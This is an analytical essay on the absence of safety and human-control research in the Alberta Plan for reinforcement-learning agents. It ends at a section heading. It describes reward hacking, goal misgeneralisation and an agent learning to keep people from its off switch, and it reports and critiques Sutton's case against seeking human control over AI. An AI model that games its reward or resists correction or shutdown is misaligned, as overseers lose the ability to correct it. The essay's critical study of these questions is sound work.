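# The Absence of Safety and Control Research in the Alberta Plan for AI Research

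## The Alberta Plan and the kind of agent it aims to build

The Alberta Plan is a twelve-step research programme in artificial intelligence (AI) that aims to build a computer agent that learns from its own experience for as long as it runs, with no separate period of training. Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, of the University of Alberta and DeepMind's Alberta office, set it out in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) as a plan for the next five to ten years. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to gain as much reward as possible over time. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed started a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the same ideas (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

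None of the twelve steps deals with how people would keep such an agent safe or correct it once it is running. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, and much of the disagreement depends on how the agent works.

The plan is basic research. In a 2022 talk, summarised in Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), Sutton described it as a retreat in which researchers go back to the foundations of RL and solve each problem in the simplest setting where it arises. (Amii is the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, where all three hold fellowships.) Sutton still had large ambitions for the plan, and put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four.

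### Observation, action and reward

An example would be a household robot built to keep a flat tidy, which makes one decision a minute. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and a battery reading, and a reward, which is a single number. It then sends back an action. Everything outside the agent counts as its environment, including the people who live in the flat. The designers decide how to compute the reward. They might give plus 1 for each object put in its place, minus 5 for each thing broken, and 0 otherwise.

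In reinforcement learning, the reward defines the agent's goal. If the agent's owner hates being woken at night but the reward has no term for noise, the goal itself doesn't discourage the agent from making noise at night.

Sutton and his co-authors first state the objective as the total reward summed over time. For an agent that never stops, this total can grow without limit under good and mediocre behaviour alike, so it cannot rank the two. One common remedy is discounting, which shrinks rewards the further off they are. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and one 1,000 steps away for almost nothing. From step 5 onwards the plan turns instead to the average reward per step:

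r = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps, and E is the expected value, the average over random outcomes. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) define this quantity for any policy, or rule for choosing actions, and note that it gives immediate and delayed rewards equal weight.

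Suppose a careful robot puts away 27 objects an hour and breaks nothing. Its average reward is 27/60, or 0.45 per step. A hasty robot puts away 30 and breaks one thing, so it averages (30 − 5)/60, or about 0.42, and the careful policy scores higher. If the designers had set the penalty for breakage at 2 instead of 5, the hasty policy would score higher, averaging about 0.47.

Since T goes to infinity, no finite stretch of low reward changes r. A robot could stop tidying for a month to learn a better way of working without lowering r, provided that its later rate of reward was higher. Skills that no longer bring reward don't count towards r either, so the ability to dust a piano is worth nothing once the owner has given the piano away. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives both the focus on long-term reward and the disregard for tasks that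 never return as reasons to prefer average reward for agents that keep learning.

To guarantee a single best average reward, Wan and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. This assumption is common in the field and makes the proofs manageable, but it matters for safety because it leaves irreversible events out of the theory. In a real flat, a robot might smash an heirloom that can't be replaced, or its owner might scrap it, after which it could earn no more reward.

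### Value, models, planning and options

The agent receives reward one step at a time, and most steps bring none. To choose actions well, it needs a value function, which is its learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Our robot earns 0 reward whether it is beside a cluttered table with a full battery or far from its charger with an empty battery, but its value function should rate these situations very differently.

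With average reward, value measures how far the coming rewards will run above or below the usual rate. Wan and colleagues' algorithm learns this from an error that it computes after every step:

δ = R − R̄ + (value of the best action now) − (value of the action just taken)

R̄ is the agent's running estimate of its average reward. Suppose the robot puts away a sock (R = 1), R̄ is 0.45, and the two value terms cancel. The error is 0.55, so the algorithm adds a small fraction of that to its estimate for the action just taken and also raises R̄ slightly.

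Wan and colleagues tested the method on a queuing problem that the Alberta Plan also lists as a test for step 6. Customers with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 ask for one of ten servers. The agent accepts or rejects each customer, and its reward is the priority of each customer it serves. It soon learned to accept everyone, which yields a reward of about 2.2 per step. In a typical run, the reward then rose to about 2.6, and the best possible is close to 2.7. The problem has only 88 combinations of situation and action. The proofs cover problems of this kind, in which the agent can keep a table entry for every case, which a household robot could never do.

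The agent also learns a transition model, which predicts the next situation and reward from the present situation and an action. To plan, the agent uses this model to predict the likely outcome of a possible action, rates that outcome with its value function, and adjusts its policy accordingly. The Alberta Plan has the agent do this in the background while it continues to act. If a decision needs more thought, the agent can delay committing to it while it plans further.

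Planning a whole morning in one-minute steps would be impractical, so the agent needs options. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. For example, the option "clear the table" stops when the table is bare. Once an agent has learned where an option leads and how much reward it collects along the way, it can plan with options much as it plans with single actions.

### Four commitments

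Sutton and his co-authors name four features that set their approach apart from current practice.

The Alberta Plan's agent learns from ordinary experience, meaning its observations, actions and rewards. Nobody gives it a prepared training set, labels or access to the inner workings of its world. The Alberta Plan accepts that human input can improve an AI's performance, but gives it low priority because it holds that methods relying on such input do not scale with computing power. A person could still influence what such an agent learns, but only through its observations and rewards.

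*Temporal uniformity* means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. If the agent learns or plans, it does so at every step, and there is no period when rewards count for more or special training information is available. The robot follows the same rules on its first day in the flat as on its thousandth. Sutton and his colleagues describe this as partly a discipline they impose on themselves, and they allow that some situations may require departing from it.

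Computers keep getting cheaper and faster, so the Alberta Plan favours methods that improve with more computing power, chiefly learning and search, over methods built on human insight into a particular task. Sutton made the general case for such methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Computing power is always limited, however, and an agent that takes too long to decide may act too late, so the design has to balance the quality of a decision against its speed.

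The environment may contain other intelligent beings, and the agent may learn to communicate, cooperate or compete with them. One of these beings may be a person whom the agent serves as an assistant or prosthesis.

### The twelve steps

The steps fall into five stages, from component algorithms to complete prototypes. Sutton and his colleagues call the list provisional and expect researchers to take the steps out of order.

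| Steps | Stage | What the agent should become able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Representation and prediction | Keep learning as the world changes, build new features out of old ones, and forecast signals over time |
| 4–6 | Acting for reward | Choose actions from what it has learned, and do so in tasks that never end, scored by average reward |
| 7–9 | Planning | Learn a one-step model of the world, plan with it, and decide which situations to think about first |
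| 10–11 | Self-made abstractions | Set its own subtasks, learn options that solve them, and replace those that prove useless |
| 12 | Intelligence amplification | Increase the speed and decision-making capacity of another agent, human or artificial |

Even the early steps are ambitious. The task in Step 1 is only to track a slowly drifting target from a fixed set of inputs, but the system must also set its own step sizes. A step size is the amount by which a weight (one of the adjustable numbers that store what the system has learned) moves after an error. In most learning systems an engineer sets it. Under the plan, the system would set a separate one for every weight. This work was still unfinished in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that RL systems should keep learning while in use, cites a 2024 finding by Degris and colleagues that Adam and RMSProp, two of the most common training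 methods, are unsuitable for adapting step sizes even in a simple continual problem.

### Oak: an agent that sets its own subtasks

Step 11 is an architecture called Oak, from "options and knowledge". In the abstract of his talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), Sutton lists its three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a five-part cycle.

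In the robot, the cycle might begin when the agent constructs a feature, a signal computed from its observations, that happens to be high when the hallway is clear. If the feature helps predict reward, the agent ranks it highly and sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where the feature is high. Through practice, it finds an option that does so, learns a model of where that option leads, and makes the model available for planning. Meanwhile, a curating process tracks what planning uses. If planning never uses "clear the hallway", the agent deletes the subtask along with its option and model, and uses the space for another feature. The agent may also combine options to aim at two features at once.

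A subtask of this kind could easily go wrong by leading the agent to ignore everything except the subtask's target. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado et al., 2022) proposes that each subtask keep the original reward and add a bonus for stopping where the chosen feature is high. The bonus for feature i is (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature's strength at that moment, wᵢ is the weight the value function now gives it, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it has had. The agent thus prepares for times when the feature will matter more than it does now.

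"Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" tests the idea in a simulated world of two rooms connected by a hallway. Between the start and the hallway is a field where each step gives a reward of -1. An option that takes the shortest path to the hallway crosses the field, while a reward-respecting option goes around it. With accurate models of the options, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than using single actions alone, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower. This is good evidence that reward-respecting subtasks help planning. They don't protect against a badly chosen reward, however, because each subtask omits whatever the main reward omits. For example, if a robot's reward has no penalty for noise at night, its subtask of clearing the hallway won't have one either.

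By design, no person picks or approves these subtasks. In a May 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sutton said that an agent must be able to grow more complex while it runs, and that its builders should be proud of what it can do for itself (The Tech, 2026).

Oak is still a design. A blog summary by galtay of the 2025 talk lists eight processes that would run in parallel. Sutton's ratings of their progress range from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about Oak Lab, Sutton said the field had "a vision and inklings" of how all the steps could work.

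### How this differs from a language model

Developers build a large language model by adjusting its weights over a long period of training, then test and release it. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. Developers use RL in that training, but it ends before release. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that "the weights never change." Javed added that what a user types changes the model's state and therefore its answers, so a model can seem to learn within a conversation even though its weights stay the same.

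The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Javed gave two models from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, as examples of continual learning. As he understood it, the company collects data from many users and then updates the shared model in one batch. Updating on a single stream of experience is harder, because training on each new example tends to damage what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable". His remedy combines separate step sizes with continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new, randomly initialized units to the network. Javed doubts that anyone could add such methods to an existing language model, and would instead train a new one from scratch.

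There is also a formal definition, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) takes from Abel and colleagues. An agent stops learning if it eventually settles permanently on one of a fixed set of base behaviours. Informally, a problem calls for continual RL if the best agent never stops learning in this sense. In practice, the difference affects testing. Testers can examine a language model before release with the same weights that users will get, but if they test the household robot on Monday, its weights will be different by Friday, and with Oak its list of subtasks may be different too.

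### Two senses of "control"

Steps 4 and 6 of the plan are titled "Control I" and "Control II". In RL, control is the problem of finding behaviour that earns the most reward, a meaning that a reader familiar with the AI safety debate could easily mistake. Its counterpart is prediction, the problem of estimating how much reward a given behaviour will earn. Step 4 develops methods in which an actor selects actions and a critic estimates their value. Step 6 collects test problems that never end. The "search control" of step 9 concerns the order in which the agent considers situations when it plans. All of this is *agent control*, meaning the agent's power over its own inputs, above all its reward.

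*Human control* is people's power to direct the agent, correct it, interrupt it or switch it off. A robot could be very good at earning reward and still stop whenever its owner told it to, if its designers had found a way to ensure that. The Alberta Plan contains no step for finding one. It mentions risk only in passing, saying that every powerful technology can be abused and that more complex intelligence is expected to be good for the world overall. The learning algorithm treats the owner's use of the off switch like any other part of the environment that affects future reward. One of the main disputes is whether such an agent would learn to keep people away from the switch.

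### Terms from the safety debate

*Alignment* means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend, or care about what they care about. One way it can fail is *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. For example, the tidying robot could tip out the laundry basket, put the clothes away one by one, and start again. At one garment a minute, it would average a reward of nearly 1 per step, more than twice the 0.45 it earns by careful tidying.

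*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is sound. The agent learns a goal that fits its past experience, then keeps pursuing that goal in new situations where it no longer matches what the reward was meant to teach. For example, a robot that has only worked in homes without children may have learned that any toy not on a shelf is out of place. If it is then moved to a home with a child, it may take away toys the child is playing with. An agent that keeps learning may correct such a mistake if the reward penalises it, but only after making it.

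*Succession* is the transfer of power and resources from humans to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Sutton believes that it is inevitable and that people should welcome it.

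## What the plan and its allied organisations say about safety

The Alberta Plan itself does not mention succession. Its only statement about risk is a sentence in its second paragraph acknowledging possible abuse. In the same paragraph, Sutton and colleagues concede that the technology's consequences are hard to foresee, but they are "convinced" that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good overall.

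Failing to mention safety work is different from postponing it or opposing it. A team designing a household robot might write a specification that doesn't mention an off switch. It might instead plan the switch for version two, which at least puts the problem on record, or argue that the robot shouldn't have one. A reminder might fix the omission, but a team that opposes the switch would have to be persuaded.

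### The text of the plan

"Abuse" is harm that people do with a technology. The sentence on risk therefore leaves out harm that an agent might do without anyone wanting it, as when the robot with the laundry basket games its specification. Sutton and his co-authors do not argue for their conviction or attach conditions to it, such as that people should be able to correct the agents. The words "safety", "risk" and "alignment" do not occur in the document, and none of its 37 references is about AI safety.

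The most important gap concerns the reward, because it defines the agent's goal. All twelve steps assume a given reward. None covers who should compute it, how they would discover that it was wrong, or how they could change it while the agent was running. The steps also don't cover correcting or interrupting the agent. Sutton and his colleagues want the agent to recognise that other intelligent beings may react to what it does, but they treat this as something for the agent to learn about its environment.

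The testing in the plan covers only how well the agent learns and plans. Step 6 lists test problems, including the queuing task and a foraging game called Jellybean World, and step 8 requires new ones to "develop and illustrate capabilities". The title of step 9 includes "exploration", which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. A household robot would probably break more things by exploring than in any other way, but the text of the step covers only how the agent should direct its planning. The plan uses the word "robust" several times to describe learning methods that keep working across many problems without an expert to tune them, though a reader could easily mistake it for a safety term.

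The remark that human assistance is "not a research priority" rests on the argument about scaling, so it is about performance. It is not a claim that people should have no influence over what an agent does. Still, current alignment methods depend heavily on people judging whether a system has behaved well, so researchers who give human input low priority are unlikely to produce much that would help with alignment, even by accident.

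Sutton and colleagues changed none of this when they revised the plan. In what is probably the March 2023 version, they changed "first ten steps" to "first eleven steps" in a passage on robotics and made a few other small edits. They left the sentence on risk, the remark about human assistance and step 12 unchanged, including step 12's misspelling of "amplification" as "applification".

### Intelligence amplification

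Step 12, in which one agent amplifies the intelligence of another, comes closest to the subject of safety because the second agent can be a person. Sutton and his colleagues describe two versions. The simpler one, which they compare to an external cerebellum, would mainly supply predictions. In the flat, it might learn to predict when a pan will boil over, then buzz the owner's wristband in time. The more advanced one, which they compare to an external cortex, would also form policies and make plans, so it might plan the whole dinner and tell the owner what to do next.

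This kind of work could help with safety, because people who understand more and decide faster might be better at supervising a powerful agent. But the step doesn't require that the person stay in charge. The wristband could pass the test even if its owner didn't know why it buzzed, couldn't overrule it, and could no longer cook without it. The Alberta Plan also proposes studying pairs of artificial agents. The preliminary example it cites is an experiment by Pilarski and others in which a machine's learned predictions served as signals to a second agent. Using one artificial agent to make another more capable gives people no extra control over either.

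The Alberta Plan says that research on intelligence amplification and robotics should run alongside the other steps, in sequences yet to be worked out. Intelligence amplification's place at the end of the list therefore does not mean that it is considered unimportant.

### Why silence need not mean neglect

The Alberta Plan is basic research, and it states that immediate applications are not its concern. The target-tracking system in step 1 could not hurt anyone, and a researcher working on it has no obvious reason to discuss off switches. The plan also states that it is not meant to limit what members of the research teams do individually. It records what Sutton and his co-authors have agreed to do together, so a member could work full-time on safety without departing from it. They also ask readers to point out related work they have missed.

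This defence suits the early steps better than the later ones. Steps 8, 10 and 11 each produce a complete prototype agent, and the plan's five-to-ten-year timeline, which began in 2022, would end by about 2032. The plan also orders its steps to meet difficult issues as early as possible and solve them in the simplest setting available, and safety questions would fit that approach. Researchers could study interruption in a world as small as the queuing problem, for example by letting an operator close the desk and seeing whether the agent learns to prevent it. The absence of such a step suggests that the authors did not count safety among the difficult issues of intelligence, or that they thought it was someone else's job.

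Sutton and his colleagues propose working on component algorithms and complete systems in parallel, accepting some wasted effort. Researchers cannot build a complete system without the right components, and cannot be sure which components they need until they have built one. The same reasoning would support starting on safeguards before the agent is finished, even if a defender of the plan argued that nobody can design them for an agent that does not exist yet.

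### The co-authors and other Alberta researchers

Sutton has argued elsewhere against trying to control AI, so his view is close to that of the team that opposes the switch in the robot example. His co-authors may not agree. A brief search found no public statement on AI risk by Bowling or Pilarski. The sentence in the plan commits them to believing that more intelligence will be good overall, but they could believe this and still want strong human control.

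According to his Amii profile, Pilarski researches human-machine interaction, rehabilitation technology and assistive robotics. He is also affiliated with a rehabilitation hospital. An assistive device is of little use unless it does what its wearer wants, so this work deals with human control in practice. Its methods may not carry over to an agent that chooses its own subtasks.

Other Alberta researchers work on safety more directly. Martha White and Adam White, both Amii Fellows, founded RL Core, a company that applies machine learning to industrial control. In *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), an episode of Amii's podcast, the RL Core engineer Revan MacQueen discusses how to design systems that operators can trust. The example is a water treatment plant, where Amii describes safety as the top priority. Adam White has worked on the plan's ideas as well as on safe control.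 He co-wrote the paper on reward-respecting subtasks, from which step 10 takes its method.

RL Core's problem is much narrower than the one the Alberta Plan raises. A treatment plant has a fixed purpose and trained operators watching over it, while an Oak agent would, by design, have neither. But RL Core's work is evidence against any claim that Alberta's RL community ignores safety.

### From DeepMind Alberta to Openmind

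Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski founded DeepMind's Alberta office in 2017 and still worked there in October 2022, as Amii noted in its account of the plan. They may have left safety to colleagues elsewhere in the company, but none of them seems to have said so. The office closed in 2023. None of the organisations that took up the plan afterwards appears to have a safety team.

Openmind was the first of these organisations to devote itself to the plan. In a May 2023 keynote covered in Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*, Sutton described it as a non-profit that would rely on donors and publish its research openly. His partners were Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, former colleagues from DeepMind. According to The Logic's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, the launch was due in October.

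Sutton also discussed risk in the keynote, distinguishing "Tool AI" such as ChatGPT, which is powerful only when a person uses it, from "Agent AI", which learns and adapts through experience. He dismissed as impossible some people's fear that a tool could develop into an agent on its own: "It doesn't happen by chance, it takes a lot of work." He suggested that fears of human extinction were unfounded and predicted that mostly good things would happen. His point about tools may be right, but it offers little reassurance about the Alberta Plan, because carrying out the plan means doing the work needed to build an agent.

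On its home page, the Openmind Research Institute names the Alberta Plan as its starting point and lists five research questions. Four concern how minds form, learn, reorganise themselves and reason, and the fifth is how synthetic and human minds can "coexist, cohabit, and co-operate". This is the closest any of the plan's allied organisations comes to making safety a research topic, but the page doesn't explain the question. It also differs from the usual question in safety research, because two parties can coexist even if neither can switch the other off. One Openmind fellow, John Martin, has studied the expressivity of rewards, meaning which goals a reward can capture, which is obviously relevant to how people should choose one.

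Openmind also has a project called the "robot kindergarten" in Beijing with a Chinese technology company. In a July 2026 interview reported in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton said that most robots break easily because their makers built them to carry out instructions precisely. The partners want robots that can survive months of trial and error, much as small children spend years learning to walk and grasp. Sutton hopes to raise these robots with care, as individuals that can mature, and to guide them into serving human society. This would let people influence the robots during their lives. He did not explain what the teachers would do with a robot that had learned something harmful.

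He made one suggestion about reward in the same interview, which was that an agent could speed up its learning by measuring its own progress and treating that progress as an internal reward. A baby seems to do this when it tires of one toy and moves to another. Safety researchers would want to know how such a reward combines with the main one, since a household robot that was strongly rewarded for learning might keep experimenting with its owner's dishes for as long as it learned from the results.

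### Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

In September 2023 Sutton joined Keen Technologies, which the game programmer John Carmack had founded the year before to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Amii's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), connects Sutton's work there with the Alberta Plan. It gives the partners' aim as a genuine AI prototype by 2030 and does not mention safety. Carmack's later talk on the company's work, Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), centres on a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. According to EMARKETER's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI*, Carmack believes that safety work can wait, and he told an interviewer in 2022 that he stayed away from discussions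 of AI ethics.

Sutton and Javed left Keen for technical reasons in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The company's first research post is about NetworkIDBD, a learning algorithm whose name recalls Sutton's 1992 method for adapting step sizes. BetaKit, citing Oak Lab's website, reports the aims of learning from experience and using far less energy.

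Safety barely comes up in the long interview about Oak Lab that Sequoia Capital published. When one of the hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton said he did not think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them. He thought large language models might be at risk instead. When the founders say they want to be "super aligned", they are talking about the members of their team.

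Two other passages in the interview relate more directly to human control. Javed argued that systems could learn to do everything "if you could remove the humans from the loop". He was talking about the people who prepare data and build simulators, so his remark reflects the Alberta Plan's view of human assistance and is not a proposal to abolish supervision. He also wants users to be able to teach their own copy of a model something specific, which would give each user more influence than they have over a model shared by millions.

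Sutton said the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people check it during training and then freeze the weights. An agent that keeps learning has no such point, and he said Oak Lab's biggest ambition was to build a mind that keeps itself consistent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". Solving this reliability problem would make such an agent more predictable, but it would not guarantee good goals. The robot that tips out the laundry basket every evening could do so even if its beliefs about laundry were consistent.

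### Openness and misuse

Sutton did give one argument about safety in July 2026. 金 reports him saying that making advanced knowledge more transparent reduces the risk of misuse, which he presented as a reason to value Openmind, which places no intellectual property restrictions on its research. Oak Lab, as a company, will need to protect some core technology with patents for a short time, although Sutton thinks no technical secret can last forever.

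Publishing methods openly lets more people find flaws and prepare defences, and it prevents any single group from keeping a powerful technique to itself. It also makes the technique available to anyone who wants to misuse it. Which effect is larger probably depends on what researchers release, since a trained agent capable of serious harm would probably help a criminal far more than a paper on step sizes. The argument for openness, like the sentence in the Alberta Plan, concerns misuse and does not address an agent whose own goals are wrong.

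### Comparison with DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind, Sutton's former employer, has published a much fuller account of what safety might require. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing AI from causing harm on a scale that would significantly affect humanity. It distinguishes misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes that a system makes without realising the consequences, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people or systems with no single one at fault. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The table compares some of its proposals with the closest material in the Alberta Plan.

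| Problem | Proposal by Shah and colleagues | Closest matter in the Alberta Plan |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns the wrong goal | People judge its behaviour with help from AI, and developers train it on those judgements | A reward defines the goal, but no step covers how to choose it |
| Training fails to align the system | Treat it like an untrusted insider, monitor it and restrict its access | None |
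| An action would be irreversible | Train the system to check with the user beforehand | None |
| Exploration uncovers a way to game the reward | Allow less exploration, at some cost in creative solutions | "Exploration" in the title of step 9 |
| People misuse the system | Secure the weights and limit dangerous capabilities to approved users | An acknowledgement that abuse is possible |
| Developers need evidence that it is safe | Have a team try to break the safeguards, then set out the evidence in a structured argument | Test problems for learning and planning |

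It would be unfair to expect all of this from the Alberta Plan. Shah and colleagues wrote a safety plan for a large company that releases AI systems to the public, whereas Sutton and his co-authors wrote a short plan for research on learning. A DeepMind paper about a new learning algorithm might contain just as little about off switches. Shah and colleagues also describe their approach as a research agenda with many unsolved problems. It is fairer to compare the organisations, since DeepMind has published a safety plan and Openmind, Keen and Oak Lab do not appear to have one.

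DeepMind and Sutton hold opposing views on misuse. DeepMind's approach depends on keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, and Shah and colleagues warn that such people can switch to a less secure system if other developers do not take the same precautions. Sutton expects the risk to fall as knowledge spreads more widely.

Their expectations about timing are closer. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, the same year that Keen chose for its prototype. For most risks, they recommend waiting, which means releasing the technology in stages, watching what goes wrong, and responding. They reject this approach for severe harms because the first accident could do too much damage. They admit that some early preparation may turn out to be useless or even counterproductive.

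Shah and colleagues also leave some problems to future research, namely superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a system's goals change over time. Their proposals are for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and they favour measures that developers can add to existing training methods. They don't rule out learning after release, and even list further training during deployment as one way to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. Goal drift is an obvious worry about an agent that never stops learning. Neither DeepMind's plan nor the Alberta Plan addresses it, although Shah and colleagues at least name it as a problem that needs solving.

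## The case against seeking control over AI

In his talks and interviews, Sutton goes much further than the Alberta Plan. He predicts succession, advises people to welcome it, and argues that insisting on control of the most capable AIs would be unwise and wrong. A reader could accept either the prediction or the advice without the other.

Sutton has held views of this kind for at least a decade. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a magazine article by Garrison Lovely, cites a 2015 talk in which he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes his advice to "embrace it and prepare for it" from "AI Succession", a talk he gave in Shanghai in July 2023.

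### The four-step argument

Sutton set out his reasons for the prediction in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview for Patel's technology podcast. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
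3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable. He had made the same four points in a Shanghai keynote two weeks earlier, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

Without a common authority, nobody can make every country stop. If one country stopped at human-level AI, another could carry on, and the agents it built would compete with everyone else. This is a fair description of the world today, but succession would be inevitable only if governments kept failing to agree for as long as it took to build superintelligence. Governments have sometimes agreed on strict limits without a common ruler, as when they decided in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreement on AI would be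 harder, because industry could find substitutes for those chemicals, while a country that gave up superintelligence might be giving up a huge military and economic advantage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the Patel interview, refused to assume that humans will always be unable to coordinate and did not accept that a transition to AI dominance is the only option.

Given enough time, researchers will almost certainly work out how to build intelligent machines. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's account of a lecture Sutton gave there that June, reports his estimate that superintelligent agents are several decades away, and that agents able to design and replicate things without prompting would take longer still. If he is right, researchers have decades to study what goals such agents would have and how people could influence those goals.

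The step from human-level to superhuman AI is also plausible. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and nothing suggests that human ability is a natural limit.

The claim that power goes to the most intelligent is less secure. It is often false within human societies, where wealth, family, numbers and luck do much to determine who holds power, and the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. Sutton presumably has larger differences in mind, such as the one between humans and other animals, where the more intelligent side clearly has more power. He also favors the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, since money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, and beings that are better at achieving goals will tend to collect them.

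But the same definition doesn't specify whose goals the power would serve. A very capable agent might want to help the residents of a flat, or it might want only to put socks in drawers. It would gain power and use its resources for its goal in either case, but the residents would be much better off if it wanted to help them.

The conclusion is also broad because it includes augmented humans. If people with brain implants or very good AI assistants held most of the power, succession in Sutton's sense would have taken place even if no machine had goals of its own. This makes the prediction easier to believe but less informative, since it covers both futures in which people's children and grandchildren are in charge and futures in which there are no people.

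### Inevitable successors can still differ

Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps. He still wanted people to influence what the successors would be like, and the four steps give no reason to think they can't. Founders of family firms spend so much effort choosing and training the right successor because someone is certain to succeed them.

Anthony Aguirre makes a stronger version of Sutton's prediction but draws the opposite lesson. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says he believes people will not be able to control true superintelligence at all, and compares the attempt to a fern controlling General Motors. He concludes that superintelligence will probably have to be aligned for people to survive, and that the prospect of losing control makes it more urgent to get the goals right beforehand.

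Sutton told Patel that the possible successions could have good, less good or bad outcomes. To argue from this against trying to shape the outcome, he would need a further premise, either that people cannot affect which outcome occurs or that they ought not to try.

Some of what he said in the same interview makes the first of these hard to defend. He described AI as a transition from replication to design. People can already make new intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. He said they will understand the intelligence they design, so they will be able to change it in different ways and at different speeds. If designers can do that, they can presumably also affect what their creations care about.

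Someone could reply that the designers of an agent such as Oak would understand only its learning algorithm. What the agent learned would depend on its experience, and might be as opaque to them as a child's mind is to its parents. That would make its character hard to shape. It would also undercut Sutton's claim that people understand the minds they design, and would be a good reason to study how learned goals form.

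### The case for decentralised cooperation

Sutton's main political argument is about who would control AI. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at a California mathematics institute, he likens the politics of AI to the politics of people. In both, he favours decentralised cooperation, in which many parties with their own goals deal with each other voluntarily, over centralised control based on fear and safety.

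In Singapore, Sutton said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control". He was responding to the moderator, Bryan Low, who had mentioned people who want developers to work behind closed doors for safety reasons. NUS reports that Sutton fears central authorities will take too much power and abuse it, or slow everything down. He also thinks central control hinders cooperation, which he regards as the source of everything good in the world. In Shanghai, he added that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it.

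This argument has considerable merit. An authority able to stop anyone anywhere from building superintelligence would have to monitor laboratories and data centres around the world, and a government that controlled it could use the same powers against its opponents. A mistake by that authority would affect everybody. With many independent developers, one developer's bad decision is less likely to affect everyone, and people who dislike one system can use another. The Sequoia Capital interview of 2026 also provides a technical reason to expect many AIs. Sutton expects a single design but many minds, each shaped by its own experience. Javed pointed out that the two largest systems in the world could never model each other fully, because each would be as complex as the other, so no single system could learn everything.

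Having many AI agents check one another might not protect people. Copies of one design could share the same flaw, however different their experiences. A balance of power among thousands of superintelligent agents could also be very stable and still exclude people, much as the great powers of the nineteenth century kept each other in check while dividing up other people's land.

The larger difficulty is that safety research is different from central control. If each household can switch off its own robot, control is about as decentralised as it can be. Studying whether an agent learns to resist interruption doesn't require a central authority either. Sutton's argument counts against some proposals for governing AI, such as a worldwide ban or a rule that only a few approved companies may develop it, but not against the research that the Alberta Plan leaves out. Leaving it out could even make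 central control more likely, because governments that fear a technology and have no technical means of making it safe may see no option except to restrict who can have it.

His remark about motives has a similar limit. A company that sells fire alarms benefits from the fear of fire, which is a reason to check its figures but not evidence of how often houses burn down.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of RL agents, made a related complaint in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). To Byrnes, Sutton seems to imagine only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible, even if humans may die out as a result, or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes calls this a false dichotomy because people could also try to work out how to build a superintelligence motivated to treat them well. He argues that this means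 proposing specific technical plans and letting others look for flaws in them.

### Cooperation between unequal parties

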